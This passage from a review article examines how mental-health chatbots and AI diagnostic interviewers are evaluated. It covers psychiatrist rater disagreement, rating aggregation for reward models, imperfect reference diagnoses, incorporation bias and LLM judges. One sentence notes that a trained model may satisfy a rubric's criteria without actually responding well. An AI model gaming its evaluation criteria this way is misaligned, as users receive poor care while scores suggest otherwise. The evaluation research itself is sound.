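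The argument that C's ratings form a coherent whole also contains a mistake. The paper takes C's high scores on the harm factors to mean that C found the replies more dangerous, but on the study's own scale they mean that C found the replies safer than A or B did. A rater could consider a reply harmless yet inadequate, but the paper doesn't attribute that view to C. The lowest safety scores came from B, who cared most about engagement, rather than from A, who put safety first. The interviews therefore explain the harm ratings rather badly, although they explain the boundaries ratings quite well.

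The psychiatrists may also have rated their overall impression more than the eight separate factors. B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, although a warm reply can easily lack a disclaimer. Across all three psychiatrists, severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91. This is partly because safe replies get a 5 on both, but the researchers conclude that the experts relied on a general sense of risk.

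The narrow range of scores also matters, because the ICC falls when the things rated are alike, as it would in a clinic where all the patients are severely depressed. The average rating was about 3.9, and the three ratings of a reply typically lay about half a point from their mean, roughly the spread of ratings of 4, 4 and 3. Adding a few dozen very bad replies would have raised the ICC without changing anyone's standards. The low ICC is still a problem for developers, who need experts to tell apart the fairly good replies that current models produce.

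Three raters are too few to connect the ratings to clinical outlooks with any confidence. Each outlook had one representative, so there is no way to separate C's cultural orientation from C's personal strictness. The interviews came after the ratings, so the raters may have been justifying scores they had already given. It would help to recruit several psychiatrists with each outlook and ask them about it before they rate the replies.

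Having the same people rate the same replies twice would help even more. As *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, repeated judgments can distinguish a rater's stable tendencies from ambiguity in the item. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such data. The random part of the disagreement could be large. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) cite a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies with atypical cells and repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

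B also said that a rater judging a single reply to a stranger has to imagine the person receiving it, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Two psychiatrists with identical principles could disagree for that reason alone.

Borgohain and Mariathas found evidence that physicians disagree more when a question is missing information. They analysed 60,896 judgments in which physicians decided whether an AI's answer to a health question met a particular criterion. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, 13.4% when the only uncertainty was medical, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. If differences in medical opinion were the main cause, disagreement should have been higher where medicine has no settled answer. However, missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it remains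 unexplained.

The same analysis found that differences in how strict the physicians were overall accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in ratings. Such differences mattered far more among the three psychiatrists. General medicine may be less divided than psychiatry, but the physicians also had an easier task, because a yes-or-no criterion leaves less room for personal standards than a five-point scale for empathy.

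### Asking something narrower

Sinha, Guttal and colleagues (2026), in *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?*, tested agreement on a question of therapeutic strategy. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) helps people to examine the thoughts behind their distress. At each turn of a simulated conversation, a model wrote three replies, each following a different principle:

- validation and reflection, which acknowledges the person's feelings without challenging the thought;
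- Socratic questioning, which asks questions that help the person to examine it;
- alternative perspective, which offers another way to see the situation.

Each model chose one of three options. Eight reviewers then decided whether to keep its choice, prefer one of the other two or reject all three. Their agreement was close to chance, with kappa between 0.024 and 0.123 depending on the model. Sinha and colleagues conclude that judging what is therapeutically appropriate is inherently subjective.

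That conclusion is too strong for this evidence. The reviewers included graduate students, industry practitioners and a professor of computer science, and each saw only three conversations. They also had no way to say that two replies were equally good. If they often thought so, they would have had to choose more or less arbitrarily, and kappa would be low even if they all had the same view of therapy.

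The reviewers also disagreed about what the replies contained. When they rated how strongly each principle appeared in a reply, alpha ranged from −0.01 to 0.43. Whether a reply contains a Socratic question is a matter of description, so different views of good care can't easily explain a low figure. Unclear definitions or too little reviewer training are more likely causes.

Other studies have found much better agreement with more specific questions. Shin and colleagues asked two psychiatrists who checked the *DIPSY* interviews whether a model's list of possible diagnoses fitted the evidence so far, and whether its next question would help to decide between them. The ICCs were 0.63 and 0.77. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts rated 60 replies and reached a kappa of 0.80 on how far the reply soothed the user, but only 0.40 on how far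 it endorsed what the user had said. The reliability of the same experts can evidently vary with the question.

Suicide is the most important comparison because it was among the topics that most divided Jafari's psychiatrists. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations. Their form had 30 items about specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked a direct question about suicidal thoughts. The clinicians trained with the form and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Alpha was 0.77.

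This is good evidence that clinicians can rate replies about suicide consistently, and that Jafari and colleagues are too pessimistic about calibration. But the clinicians agreed partly because the form's criteria had settled disputes in advance. Under those criteria, it is "suboptimal" not to disclose the chatbot's AI status or remind the user of it, so A would have had to mark such replies down even if A thought the reminder didn't matter. All six clinicians also worked for Spring Health, the company behind the form, and may already have shared its approach.

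In a quarter of the judgments, at least one of the three clinicians dissented. The most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. The scoring rule may contribute to this, because a single serious fault determines the whole rating. If one clinician thinks the chatbot asked about suicide clearly enough and another doesn't, they can give opposite ratings even if they agree about everything else.

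### What to do with a 5, a 4 and a 2

Suppose three experts rate a reply 5, 4 and 2, for an average of 3.67. Ratings of 4, 4 and 3 have the same average, so anyone who sees only the average can't tell whether the experts broadly agreed or were divided.

The method of combining ratings also affects how a model behaves after training. In the usual training method, people compare or rate replies, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If different experts rate different replies, the reward model can link a subject with low scores only because a strict expert rated those replies. If C had rated all the replies about suicide and A all those about ADHD, the reward model would have learned to predict low scores for how chatbots handle boundaries when the subject is suicide.

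Asking experts to choose between two replies to the same message removes differences in general strictness, since a strict rater and a lenient one can prefer the same reply. But *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that these comparisons don't record how strong a preference is. Experts can also still disagree about which reply is better, as Sinha's reviewers did.

**Averaging** works well when the differences between raters are random, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The reliability of an average over k raters is

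k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

For all of Jafari's factors together, the ICC for a single rater is 0.269. Averaging the scores of three raters raises it to 0.525, and reaching 0.75 would take nine raters, or 32 for boundaries alone. Even then, the result would be a stable estimate of psychiatrists' average opinion, which may not match anyone's idea of good care.

Averaging expert scores isn't always a problem in training, because training favors the reply with the highest average and doesn't require the model to imitate one that scored 3.67. In the dispute between A and C, adding a disclaimer would greatly improve C's score and probably lower A's only slightly. Averaging causes trouble when one expert sees a change as an improvement and another sees it as a fault. If A wanted crisis numbers in the first line and B thought this would drive people away, a model might learn to put them halfway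 down, which would serve neither purpose well.

A **majority vote** with a pass mark of 4 would turn the 5, 4 and 2 into "acceptable". This protects against one careless rater, but if the same person always dissents, that person's view never counts, however good their reasons. A model trained on the majority verdicts of A, B and C would rarely learn that a missing disclaimer might matter.

Statistical models of the raters estimate how strict or reliable each person is and adjust for it. Subtracting each rater's average would correct for C rating suicide and A rating ADHD, but it would also erase almost all of C's objection to the missing disclaimers, because C made that objection to nearly every reply. A model that gives less weight to people who differ from the rest would do something similar, in effect treating a minority opinion as poor work. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026)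 describes another approach, jury learning, which predicts each rater's judgment separately and lets the developer decide who sits on the jury, though the developer then has to defend that choice.

Narrower rubrics make the expert labels more consistent and help a developer see which behaviour to fix. But whoever writes the rubric makes the contested decisions, and a model trained on it learns their policy. The model may also learn to meet the rubric's criteria without responding well. For example, a chatbot can ask about suicide, give a valid crisis number and mention that it is an AI, all in a tone that makes B's imagined user close the chat.

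**Keeping every judgment** avoids discarding information. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a whole distribution of ratings. It is more likely to predict separate clusters where human raters are more divided. For the ratings 5, 4 and 2, it might predict one cluster near the top and another near 2. But the chatbot still has to send one reply, so someone must set a rule for choosing it. Choosing the reply with the highest average rating brings back the problems of averaging. Blocking every reply that any expert rates 2 or lower would have removed at least 92% of the replies in Jafari's study. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the general point that training on diverse feedback can still end in a single target.

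In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several of these methods. They had 1,095 members of the public in the United States and Germany rate 1,761 replies on gender-related topics, and trained seven models to be less toxic. Training lowered the toxicity score by 0.242 when it used all the ratings, 0.229 with averaged ratings, 0.158 with the majority vote, 0.146 with one rater per reply, and 0.039 with only the replies that had unanimous ratings.

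The researchers emphasise that keeping all the ratings beat majority vote by 53%. But averaging the ratings did about as well as keeping them all, and majority vote was hardly better than asking one person. Unanimous ratings may have done poorly only because there were too few of them, since raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the replies. Lower toxicity, as judged by another language model, doesn't show that the trained models respected minority views. The experiment is a good reason to avoid majority votes and keep the disputed cases, but a weak reason to prefer a full distribution to an average, and its results may not carry over to clinicians.

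Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring agreement on each factor and averaging ratings only where agreement is adequate. Where it isn't, they would ask experts to state their clinical outlook before they start, and record it with each rating. A crisis line could then give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits its callers. Developers of a general chatbot can't do this easily, because they don't know whether the next user will be curious or in danger.

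They also suggest that strong disagreement should trigger human review or more cautious behaviour. Human review makes sense where someone is available to do it. Caution is harder to define because A and B disagree about what it requires. If a chatbot quickly gives a suicidal user a phone number and ends the conversation, one psychiatrist may consider that cautious and another may consider it dangerous.

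## How can an AI interviewer be scored when the reference diagnosis is itself uncertain?

Psychiatrists who interview the same patient separately often disagree, so any set of diagnoses used to score an AI interviewer will contain mistakes. When a reference diagnosis is wrong, the AI loses a point if it gives the correct diagnosis and gains one if it makes the same mistake, which can distort its overall score.

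### What an imperfect reference does to a score

Suppose 50 out of 100 people have depression. The reference diagnosis is right for 80% of those who have it and for 80% of those who don't. Three AI systems then interview all 100 people.

If the reference diagnosis is right for 80 of 100 people, an AI that diagnoses all 100 correctly will agree with the reference on those 80 and disagree on the other 20, so it will score 80%.

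The second AI is as accurate as the reference, but its mistakes are independent of the reference's. Out of 100 people, both are right about 64 (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong about 4 (0.2 × 0.2). Since there are only two possible answers, they also agree when both are wrong, so the AI scores 68%.

The third AI is also right about 80 people, but it is wrong about the same 20 people as the reference. It therefore scores 100%, which is higher than the perfect AI's score.

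If the AI is right with probability a, the reference is right with probability r, and their errors are independent, then

score = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

This assumes that each person in fact either has depression or does not, and that the reference and the AI each do equally well on people with and without the condition. Under these assumptions, the 50% prevalence does not affect the three scores. Prevalence does matter when researchers report the share of true cases that a system catches. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* gives an example with 1,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. The reference is right 90% of the time, so it finds 90 of the positives but also wrongly labels 90 of the 900 negatives as positive. A classifier that catches 80% of the actual positives then appears to catch only 50%.

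Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in psychiatry. If an AI and a doctor both omit the same question, they will share a mistake, and a patient who plays down their drinking can mislead them both. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a test that detects 80% of cases appears to detect 96% because its results correlate moderately (0.4) with those of the reference among people who have the disease. Very high agreement with a mediocre reference is therefore a reason for suspicion. In the example with the three AIs, no system can score above 80% without sharing some of the reference's mistakes.

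Changing the reference can also change what a study concludes. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people who labelled medical images without AI help scored 60% against the original labels and 76% against an independent radiologist's, with both classes weighted equally. AI assistance seemed to help them a lot when their work was scored against the original labels, but the benefit was smaller and less consistent against the radiologist's.

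### Correcting for the reference's mistakes

If researchers know how often the reference is right, they can run the formula backwards:

a = (score + r − 1) / (2r − 1)

If an AI's errors are independent of the reference's, an AI that scores 74% against a reference with 80% accuracy is right 90% of the time. A score of 85% against the same reference would give an impossible accuracy of 108%, which would mean that either the AI's errors overlap with the reference's or the reference is more accurate than researchers thought. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares three fuller methods, which treat missed cases and false alarms separately but still require independent errors.

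The main difficulty in psychiatry is that nobody knows the reference's accuracy, r, because measuring it would take a better reference. Agreement between clinicians gives a rough estimate. If two clinicians are equally accurate, err independently and half their patients have the condition, then kappa = (2r − 1)². The kappa of 0.28 for depression in the DSM-5 field trials would put each clinician's accuracy at about 76%, and a perfect AI would score only 76% against one of them. If the clinicians tend to make the same mistakes, their true accuracy is lower. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* develops a more general correction based on kappa, for tests where both the result and the reference depend on expert interpretation.

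Latent class analysis treats no rater as the reference. As *Molecular, parasitological and clinical diagnosis of female genital schistosomiasis* explains, it uses the pattern of agreement among several imperfect tests to estimate each test's accuracy and the chance that a given person has the disease.

Two raters aren't enough to score an AI interviewer when the reference diagnosis is uncertain. Suppose an AI and a clinician both say yes to 34 patients, both say no to 34 and disagree about 32. Two raters with 80% accuracy would produce this result, but so would a perfect AI and a clinician with 68% accuracy, or the reverse.

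Adding a third rater can make it possible to estimate each rater's accuracy. If two clinicians agree with each other on 68% of patients, and the AI agrees with each of them on 74%, then under the same assumptions as before, the clinicians are each right 80% of the time and the AI 90%. Evaluators could conclude that the AI was more accurate than either clinician without knowing any patient's true diagnosis.

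This result is attractive, but it again depends on the clinicians' errors being independent. If the two clinicians trained at the same hospital and both overlook mania in cheerful patients, the analysis will count some of their shared mistakes as truth. More elaborate versions allow for correlated errors, but they need more raters or further assumptions. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) rightly warns that an answer inferred from several raters is a product of the statistical model, not an independently verified fact.

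### A panel of experts and a crowd of clinicians

Researchers can also try to improve the reference diagnosis. In an expert panel, several specialists judge each case separately and then discuss it until they agree. This should remove mistakes made by individual specialists, but not mistakes they share.

Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, used such a panel to test ten language models. In three videotaped interviews, an actor played a patient with depression, one with mania and one with schizophrenia. The actor improvised after a briefing, so there was no script to use as an answer key. Three senior psychiatrists rated 100 symptoms in each interview as absent, present or "not assessable". All three were trainers in the AMDP system, a standard German scheme for recording psychiatric symptoms.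 They needed about three hours per video to reach unanimous ratings.

The models read transcripts, while 108 clinicians from three German hospitals watched the recordings. The two best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the panel on 72% of the ratings, compared with 68% for the average clinician. Individual clinicians' agreement ranged from 36% to 89%, and GPT-5.1 ranked at the 64th percentile among them.

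The percentile is more informative than the 72%, because the clinicians were scored against the same reference. If the panel was wrong about a symptom, the mistake could lower the clinicians' scores as well as the model's. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) cites a similar recommendation that, when the reference is subjective, researchers should compare the AI's level of agreement with that of human raters and avoid claiming accuracy.

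But a percentile depends on who else took the test. About 71% of these clinicians were doctors still in training, and the group's median experience was three years. They had the length of the video plus 15 minutes to finish rating. The Central Institute of Mental Health in Mannheim, which led the research, acknowledged in *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI’s Potential in Psychopathological Assessment* that the results don't allow a reliable comparison with experienced psychiatrists and that the figures concern individual symptoms, not diagnoses.

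GPT-5.1 agreed with the panel more often than the average clinician did, but less often than the clinicians as a group. The clinicians' most common rating matched the panel's on 231 of the 300 items (77%), compared with 216 for GPT-5.1.

GPT-5.1's position is probably also a little inflated, because Lenz and colleagues picked it as the best of ten models using the same three interviews they used to report its score. They acknowledge this and call the results upper bounds. The average across all ten models was 61% to 63%, depending on whether the prompt included the symptom definitions. On the other hand, these models are all about a year old or more, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

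Lenz and colleagues also simulated using GPT-5.1 to settle disagreements between two clinicians. Its rating was right in 52% to 71% of these cases, depending on the interview, whereas choosing one of the two clinicians at random was right in 41% to 46%. Random choice is a very weak baseline because at most one of two clinicians who disagree can be right, so it can't be right more than half the time on average. Board-certified clinicians are a better comparison, and they settled 59% to 68% of the disagreements correctly. They beat the model only on the schizophrenia interview, for which there were just three of them.

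### Waiting for later evidence

In 1983 Robert Spitzer, who later criticised the DSM-5 field trials, proposed another kind of reference. Experts would make the diagnosis after following the patient for some time, using everything known by then, including the course of the illness, the response to treatment, and reports from relatives and other clinicians. He called this the LEAD standard, for "longitudinal, expert, all data". If the woman with the online shop has another spell of sleepless energy six months after her interview, this time in front of her sister, the experts will know that the original diagnosis of depression was incomplete.

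In *Diagnostic validity of the MINI-KID disorder classifications*, Swedish researchers applied the method to children and adolescents. Two senior clinicians read each patient's records for the six months after the first visit, made their diagnoses separately and then discussed them, reaching agreement in every case.

Experts can apply the method very consistently. In *Screening efficiency of the Mood and Feelings Questionnaire (MFQ)*, two experts reached a kappa of 0.92 for depressive disorders in 30 cases. This is much higher than the agreement between separate interviews, but both experts had the same records, much like two people judging a single recording. Later evidence can also mislead, because a patient who is depressed in June may not have been depressed in January.

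Wiebel, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2026) tested an AI model against a LEAD reference in *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*. For each of 212 people, two or three psychotherapists rated the need for support from 1 (none) to 5 (potential crisis). The therapists had each person's questionnaires, written answers, clinical interview and history from a study that followed participants for ten weeks. The model used only a few short written answers, and its ratings correlated at 0.82 with the therapists' average rating.

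This is a strong result for about five minutes of a participant's time. But the correlation would be just as high if the model rated everyone a point too low, so it doesn't show that the model would refer the right people for help. The therapists also relied partly on written answers, so if a participant concealed suicidal thoughts in writing, both the therapists' rating and the model's could be wrong.

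If "all data" includes the output of the system under test, the reference diagnosis partly copies the system, an error known as incorporation bias. The protocol for *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)* notes that leaving out the output can make the diagnosis worse, because the output may contain useful information. One compromise is for the experts to decide without the output first, then look at it and decide again.

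Incorporation bias is the main worry about a prominent test of AMIE, Google's conversational system for medical diagnosis. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Two missed the appointment. Eight weeks after each visit, three doctors reviewed the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included this diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 of 98 cases (90%). The top item matched in 55 (56%).

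AMIE's suggestions could have influenced the final diagnosis. The reviewers didn't see AMIE's output, but they read the notes of doctors who had received it before the appointment, and the patients had seen AMIE's suggestions too. Suppose AMIE suggested a sinus infection, the doctor found that plausible and wrote it down, and the patient recovered within a week. The reviewers would then find a sinus infection in the records, even if the patient had actually had something else.

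Questionnaires give some evidence of how often this could have happened. Doctors who had read AMIE's material completed 44 of them, and in 57% of those they said it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The change could have been an extra question rather than a different diagnosis. In another 16 questionnaires, the doctor reported having no chance to read the material, and the remaining visits have no questionnaire.

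No diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases, and these are the cases where AMIE's suggestions could most easily have influenced the doctors' conclusions. AMIE did somewhat better in these cases than in the other 46. Its influence on the doctors could explain the difference, but so could easier illnesses, and the difference was not statistically significant. The best evidence against a large effect is that AMIE's accuracy stayed high in the 46 cases confirmed by a test. AMIE's list may have affected which tests the doctors ordered, but it could not change the results.

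A randomised trial could measure the influence of AMIE's suggestions by withholding them from half of the patients and their doctors. This would be even more important in psychiatry, where there is rarely a test to confirm the diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues excluded patients whose main complaint concerned mental health, so the 90% figure isn't evidence about psychiatric interviews.

### When the reference is one person's word

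Panels and long follow-up are expensive, so many researchers use an existing diagnosis. In *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health*, Sikström, Boehme and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online: 248 who reported that a clinician had diagnosed them with one or more of nine conditions, and 55 healthy controls. An AI interviewer called Alba, built on GPT-4, questioned them by chat or voice and estimated the likelihood of each condition. The researchers then compared how closely Alba and standard questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 matched the reported diagnoses.

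Lund University's *AI-assisted interviews increase accuracy in diagnosing mental illness* reported that Alba was more accurate for eight of the nine conditions, but the published table shows it ahead on six, level on ADHD and substance use, and behind on generalized anxiety. Only its advantages for obsessive–compulsive disorder, autism and bipolar disorder remain statistically significant after correction for nine comparisons.

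Alba outperformed the questionnaires for OCD and autism by so much partly because the questionnaires did hardly better than chance. The OCD questionnaire was positive for 57% of people who reported the diagnosis and negative for 52% of those who didn't. The agreement figures are also doubtful. Sikström and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for Alba on OCD, but their rates of correct positives (89%) and correct negatives (88%) imply a kappa of about 0.55, because only 32 participants reported OCD. The published value looks more like simple percentage agreement.

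The reference is a bigger problem. If a participant's diagnosis was wrong or out of date, Alba and the questionnaires would both lose a point for contradicting it. But a participant could tell Alba "I have OCD", and Alba would then copy the reference, like the third AI in the arithmetic. Participants can't do this in the questionnaires. Sikström and colleagues acknowledge that it may have happened in a few cases. They could check by deleting every mention of a diagnosis from the transcripts and having the model assess them again, though participants would still describe their lives in terms learned from a clinician. A check by outside researchers would be especially useful because Sikström founded the company behind Alba.

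Ratings from a psychiatrist who has just heard the answers avoid errors of memory. *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) used such ratings for 101 cancer patients. Three psychiatrists scored 39 items from 0 to 3 while they conducted the interviews, and marked the point in the recording that each score referred to. Three models later scored the same items from transcripts. The intraclass correlation (ICC) with the psychiatrists' scores was 0.87 for GPT-4o, 0.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

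When another psychiatrist rated 30 of the cases again, the ICC was 0.91, so the models came fairly close to human agreement. But a psychiatrist had asked all the questions, and each model received the full transcript and the passage that the psychiatrist had marked for each item. The results show that the models can judge what a patient has said, but not whether they would have elicited the same information if they had conducted the interview.

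Kim and colleagues then had a psychiatrist examine every case in which a model and the original psychiatrist disagreed about whether a symptom was clinically significant. The reviewer found the transcript too ambiguous to tell which judgment was right in 39% of GPT-4o's 248 disagreements, 29% of Claude's 301 and 33% of Gemini's 355. So roughly a third of the models' apparent errors may not be errors.

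That doesn't justify simply adding those points to the models' scores. The review covered only disagreements, and some of the agreements may be just as ambiguous or shared mistakes. The original psychiatrist also saw and heard the patient, so words that look ambiguous on paper may have been clear in person.

### When the right answer is "cannot tell"

If an interview doesn't contain enough evidence, an AI should be able to say so. Two studies seem to conflict on whether models do this more or less often than clinicians do.

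In the Mannheim study, GPT-5.1 marked symptoms as "not assessable" more often than the clinicians did, partly because it had no video. Nine of the symptoms, such as restlessness and odd mannerisms, depend on watching the patient. GPT-5.1 marked 63% of its ratings of these symptoms as "not assessable", while that was never the clinicians' most common rating. GPT-5.1 also used the rating more often for the other symptoms, at 19.4% against 11.4% for the clinicians.

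*Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with GPT-4o, an older model. Six clinicians and ten runs of GPT-4o conducted first interviews with simulated patients by text. The patients had known profiles, so there was much less doubt about the right answers. The scoring covered ten background facts, such as family history, living situation and alcohol use. The clinicians left 50% of these unclear, and GPT-4o left 22%.

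The two rates measure different things. Everyone in Mannheim judged interviews that someone else had conducted, so that rate depends on how much evidence each rater required. In the intake study, each interviewer chose the questions, so a fact could remain unclear because the interviewer hadn't asked about it. GPT-4o covered more of the topics on the form. Clinicians sometimes spent their limited time differently, and one used six turns in a row to explore a patient's vague answer about self-harm. In most of GPT-4o's interviews, the patient disclosed something similar and the model changed the subject.

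Shi and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that clinicians more often declined to judge without clear evidence. That is doubtful, because in the main comparison GPT-4o filled in the form for both groups from their transcripts. The clinicians' own forms agreed with GPT-4o's on 87% of the facts. The difference in questioning therefore probably explains more of the gap than a difference in caution.

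The instructions also differed, in that Lenz and colleagues told the models to rely strictly on the text, whereas the intake form allowed "probably no". Compared with the clinicians' interviews, GPT-4o's led to 2.5 times as many definite answers per session about topics that had never come up. All of these guesses were negative, and nearly all were correct because the answer to such questions is usually "no". They could still do harm, because if a patient's record says "no cannabis use" although nobody asked, the next clinician may not ask either.

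A model can say "cannot tell" more often than clinicians do without saying it about the right items. In Mannheim, GPT-5.1 declined to rate 37 items that the panel could rate, and gave a definite rating to 33 that the panel considered not assessable. For the clinicians' most common ratings, the figures were 5 and 44. The clinicians mostly erred by guessing, while the model often made both kinds of error. But some of its 37 refusals were reasonable for a reader without the video. To judge refusals fairly, researchers would need a panel that had seen only the transcript.

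How "unclear" answers are scored can change who ranks higher. In the intake study, counting them as wrong gives the clinicians 50% and GPT-4o 74%, while leaving them out gives the clinicians 100% and GPT-4o 96%.

Counting "cannot tell" as wrong rewards guessing, because a guess might earn a point. A penalty for wrong answers fixes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and "cannot tell" scores 0. A system that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 points, so it should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. The penalty should depend on the harm an error could cause, so wrongly ruling out mania before someone prescribes an antidepressant should lose far more points than getting a patient's marital status wrong. Researchers also need to report how many questions the system answered, since it could avoid all penalties by never answering.

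What the AI should do after "cannot tell" depends on why it can't tell. If nobody has asked the woman about her sleep, it should ask. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark called Safe-Psych that reveals evidence in stages and checks whether a model diagnoses, seeks clarification or abstains, although the model doesn't choose the questions itself. If ten psychiatrists who know the whole story are still divided, with seven calling it mania and three hypomania, the AI should report that split. If the reference records only the majority view, an AI that is certain of mania would score best, but other measures score the AI's probabilities directly against the 70% and 30%.

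Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by scoring the interview instead of the diagnosis. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) includes a 14-item form for this. Raters score, for example, whether the AI established when the symptoms began, explored other possible diagnoses and asked about physical illness and substance use. An AI that never asked the woman about periods of high energy could lose marks even if nobody knew that she had bipolar disorder, as long as the rater noticed the missing question.

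## Can a language model replace the expert rater?

Someone still has to fill in the form for scoring interviews, and expert panels like the one in Mannheim are slow. Many developers therefore use an LLM judge, a large language model that rates conversations in place of a human expert. LLM judges can usually distinguish a much better chatbot from a much worse one. There is weaker evidence that they can detect small differences or assess safety, and some published comparisons with human raters make the judge look better than it is for purely statistical reasons.

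### From transcript to score

Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, built a judge to evaluate and train chatbots that offer cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). It uses the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), with which supervisors assess human therapists. The scale covers eleven skills, such as setting an agenda, understanding the patient and assigning homework, and each gets a score from 0 to 6. The procedure is typical of LLM judges:

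1. The judge receives a complete transcript. Here it has ten turns, five from a simulated patient and five from the chatbot.
2. It also receives a rubric that describes what each score means. For agenda-setting, 0 means that the therapist set no agenda, 2 that the agenda was vague or incomplete, and 4 that therapist and patient agreed on specific problems to work on.
3. The prompt includes examples of things a therapist might say to show each skill.
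4. The judge cites evidence from the transcript and returns eleven scores, plus four yes-or-no safety flags. One flag is for giving medical advice, and the others are for failing to address a crisis, abuse or severe difficulty in functioning.
5. Researchers check the scores against human ratings of the same conversations.

For the last step, two CBT practitioners rated 116 conversations. Both rated 23 of these, and each of the others had one rater. Huang and colleagues tried three models as judges, with and without the examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with examples did best.

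### What a correlation of 0.56 means

This judge's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with the practitioners' scores. A rank correlation is 1 if two raters put the conversations in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Huang and colleagues compare the 0.56 with 0.59, the reliability that a 1986 study found when human raters applied the CTRS to human therapists, but the two figures are different quantities.

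The reliability, like an ICC, reflects the errors of one rater, whereas a correlation between two raters depends on the errors of both. If those errors are independent,

correlation = √(reliability of judge × reliability of human rater)

So even a perfect judge would correlate with a CTRS rater at only √0.59, or about 0.77. A second human rater as good as the first would reach 0.59. On this reading, a judge that correlates at 0.56 has a reliability of about 0.53, nearly as good as one human rater.

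That would be a respectable result, but the 1986 raters were different people scoring different therapists. A better comparison is with the two practitioners in the same study, whose rank correlation with each other averaged 0.58 over the eleven skills. Huang and colleagues describe the judge's 0.56 as an average over all eleven, but they report its scores for only nine, having dropped the two skills on which the practitioners agreed least. On those nine, the practitioners' correlation averages 0.61.

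The fair comparison is therefore 0.56 against 0.61, and 23 conversations are far too few to tell whether that gap is real. For agenda-setting alone, the practitioners' correlation was 0.58, give or take 0.33, and the judge's was 0.30. The judge's average is probably also slightly inflated, as GPT-5.1's was in Mannheim, because it comes from the best of six combinations of model and prompt.

A correlation also ignores the level of the scores. A judge could score every conversation two points too high without changing its correlation. This hardly matters for training in *TherapyGym*, where the chatbot holds four conversations with the same simulated patient and learns from those that score above the group's average. It matters a lot to someone deciding whether a chatbot is good enough to release. Three models judged the same 30 conversations by an untrained chatbot on a scale from 0 to 1, where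 0.5 corresponds to "satisfactory". Claude's average score was 0.19, DeepSeek-R1's was 0.31 and o3-mini's was 0.44. All three gave the trained chatbot a much higher score, but a developer who relied on o3-mini might have thought the untrained one nearly adequate.

### Why a judge can agree with experts better than they agree with each other

Studies often compare a judge with the average of several experts' ratings, and find that it agrees with that average better than the experts agree with each other. This can happen even if the judge is worse than every one of the experts.

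Suppose each expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, so any two experts correlate at 0.5. Averaging three experts raises the reliability to 0.75. A judge as good as one expert would correlate with that average at √(0.5 × 0.75), or 0.61. A judge with a reliability of only 0.4 would still reach 0.55. It would appear to beat the experts because it was compared with the average of three experts, which is more reliable than the single ratings the experts were compared with.

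In *When Should a Virtual Patient Ask?* (2026), four recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rated 40 cases that three nursing experts had also rated. On one of the six criteria, the models' rank correlations with the experts' average rating ranged from 0.63 to 0.79. These are good correlations, but we would need each expert's correlation with the other two to know whether the models match a single expert.

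*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026) measured rapport in transcripts of real therapy sessions. It reports an ICC of 0.806 between the model and the human raters, and 0.720 among the humans. The 0.720 is the reliability of the average of six raters, which implies only about 0.30 for a single rater. The 0.806 seems to be the reliability of the average of the model's score and the mean human score, so the two figures can't be compared.

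The model may nevertheless have been better than a typical rater. Its plain correlation with the human average was 0.676, whereas a single rater with a reliability of 0.30 would correlate at about 0.46 with the average of six others. But these raters were students with some training in psychology, and Chen and colleagues warn against treating the results as agreement with clinicians.

### When most of the answers are the same

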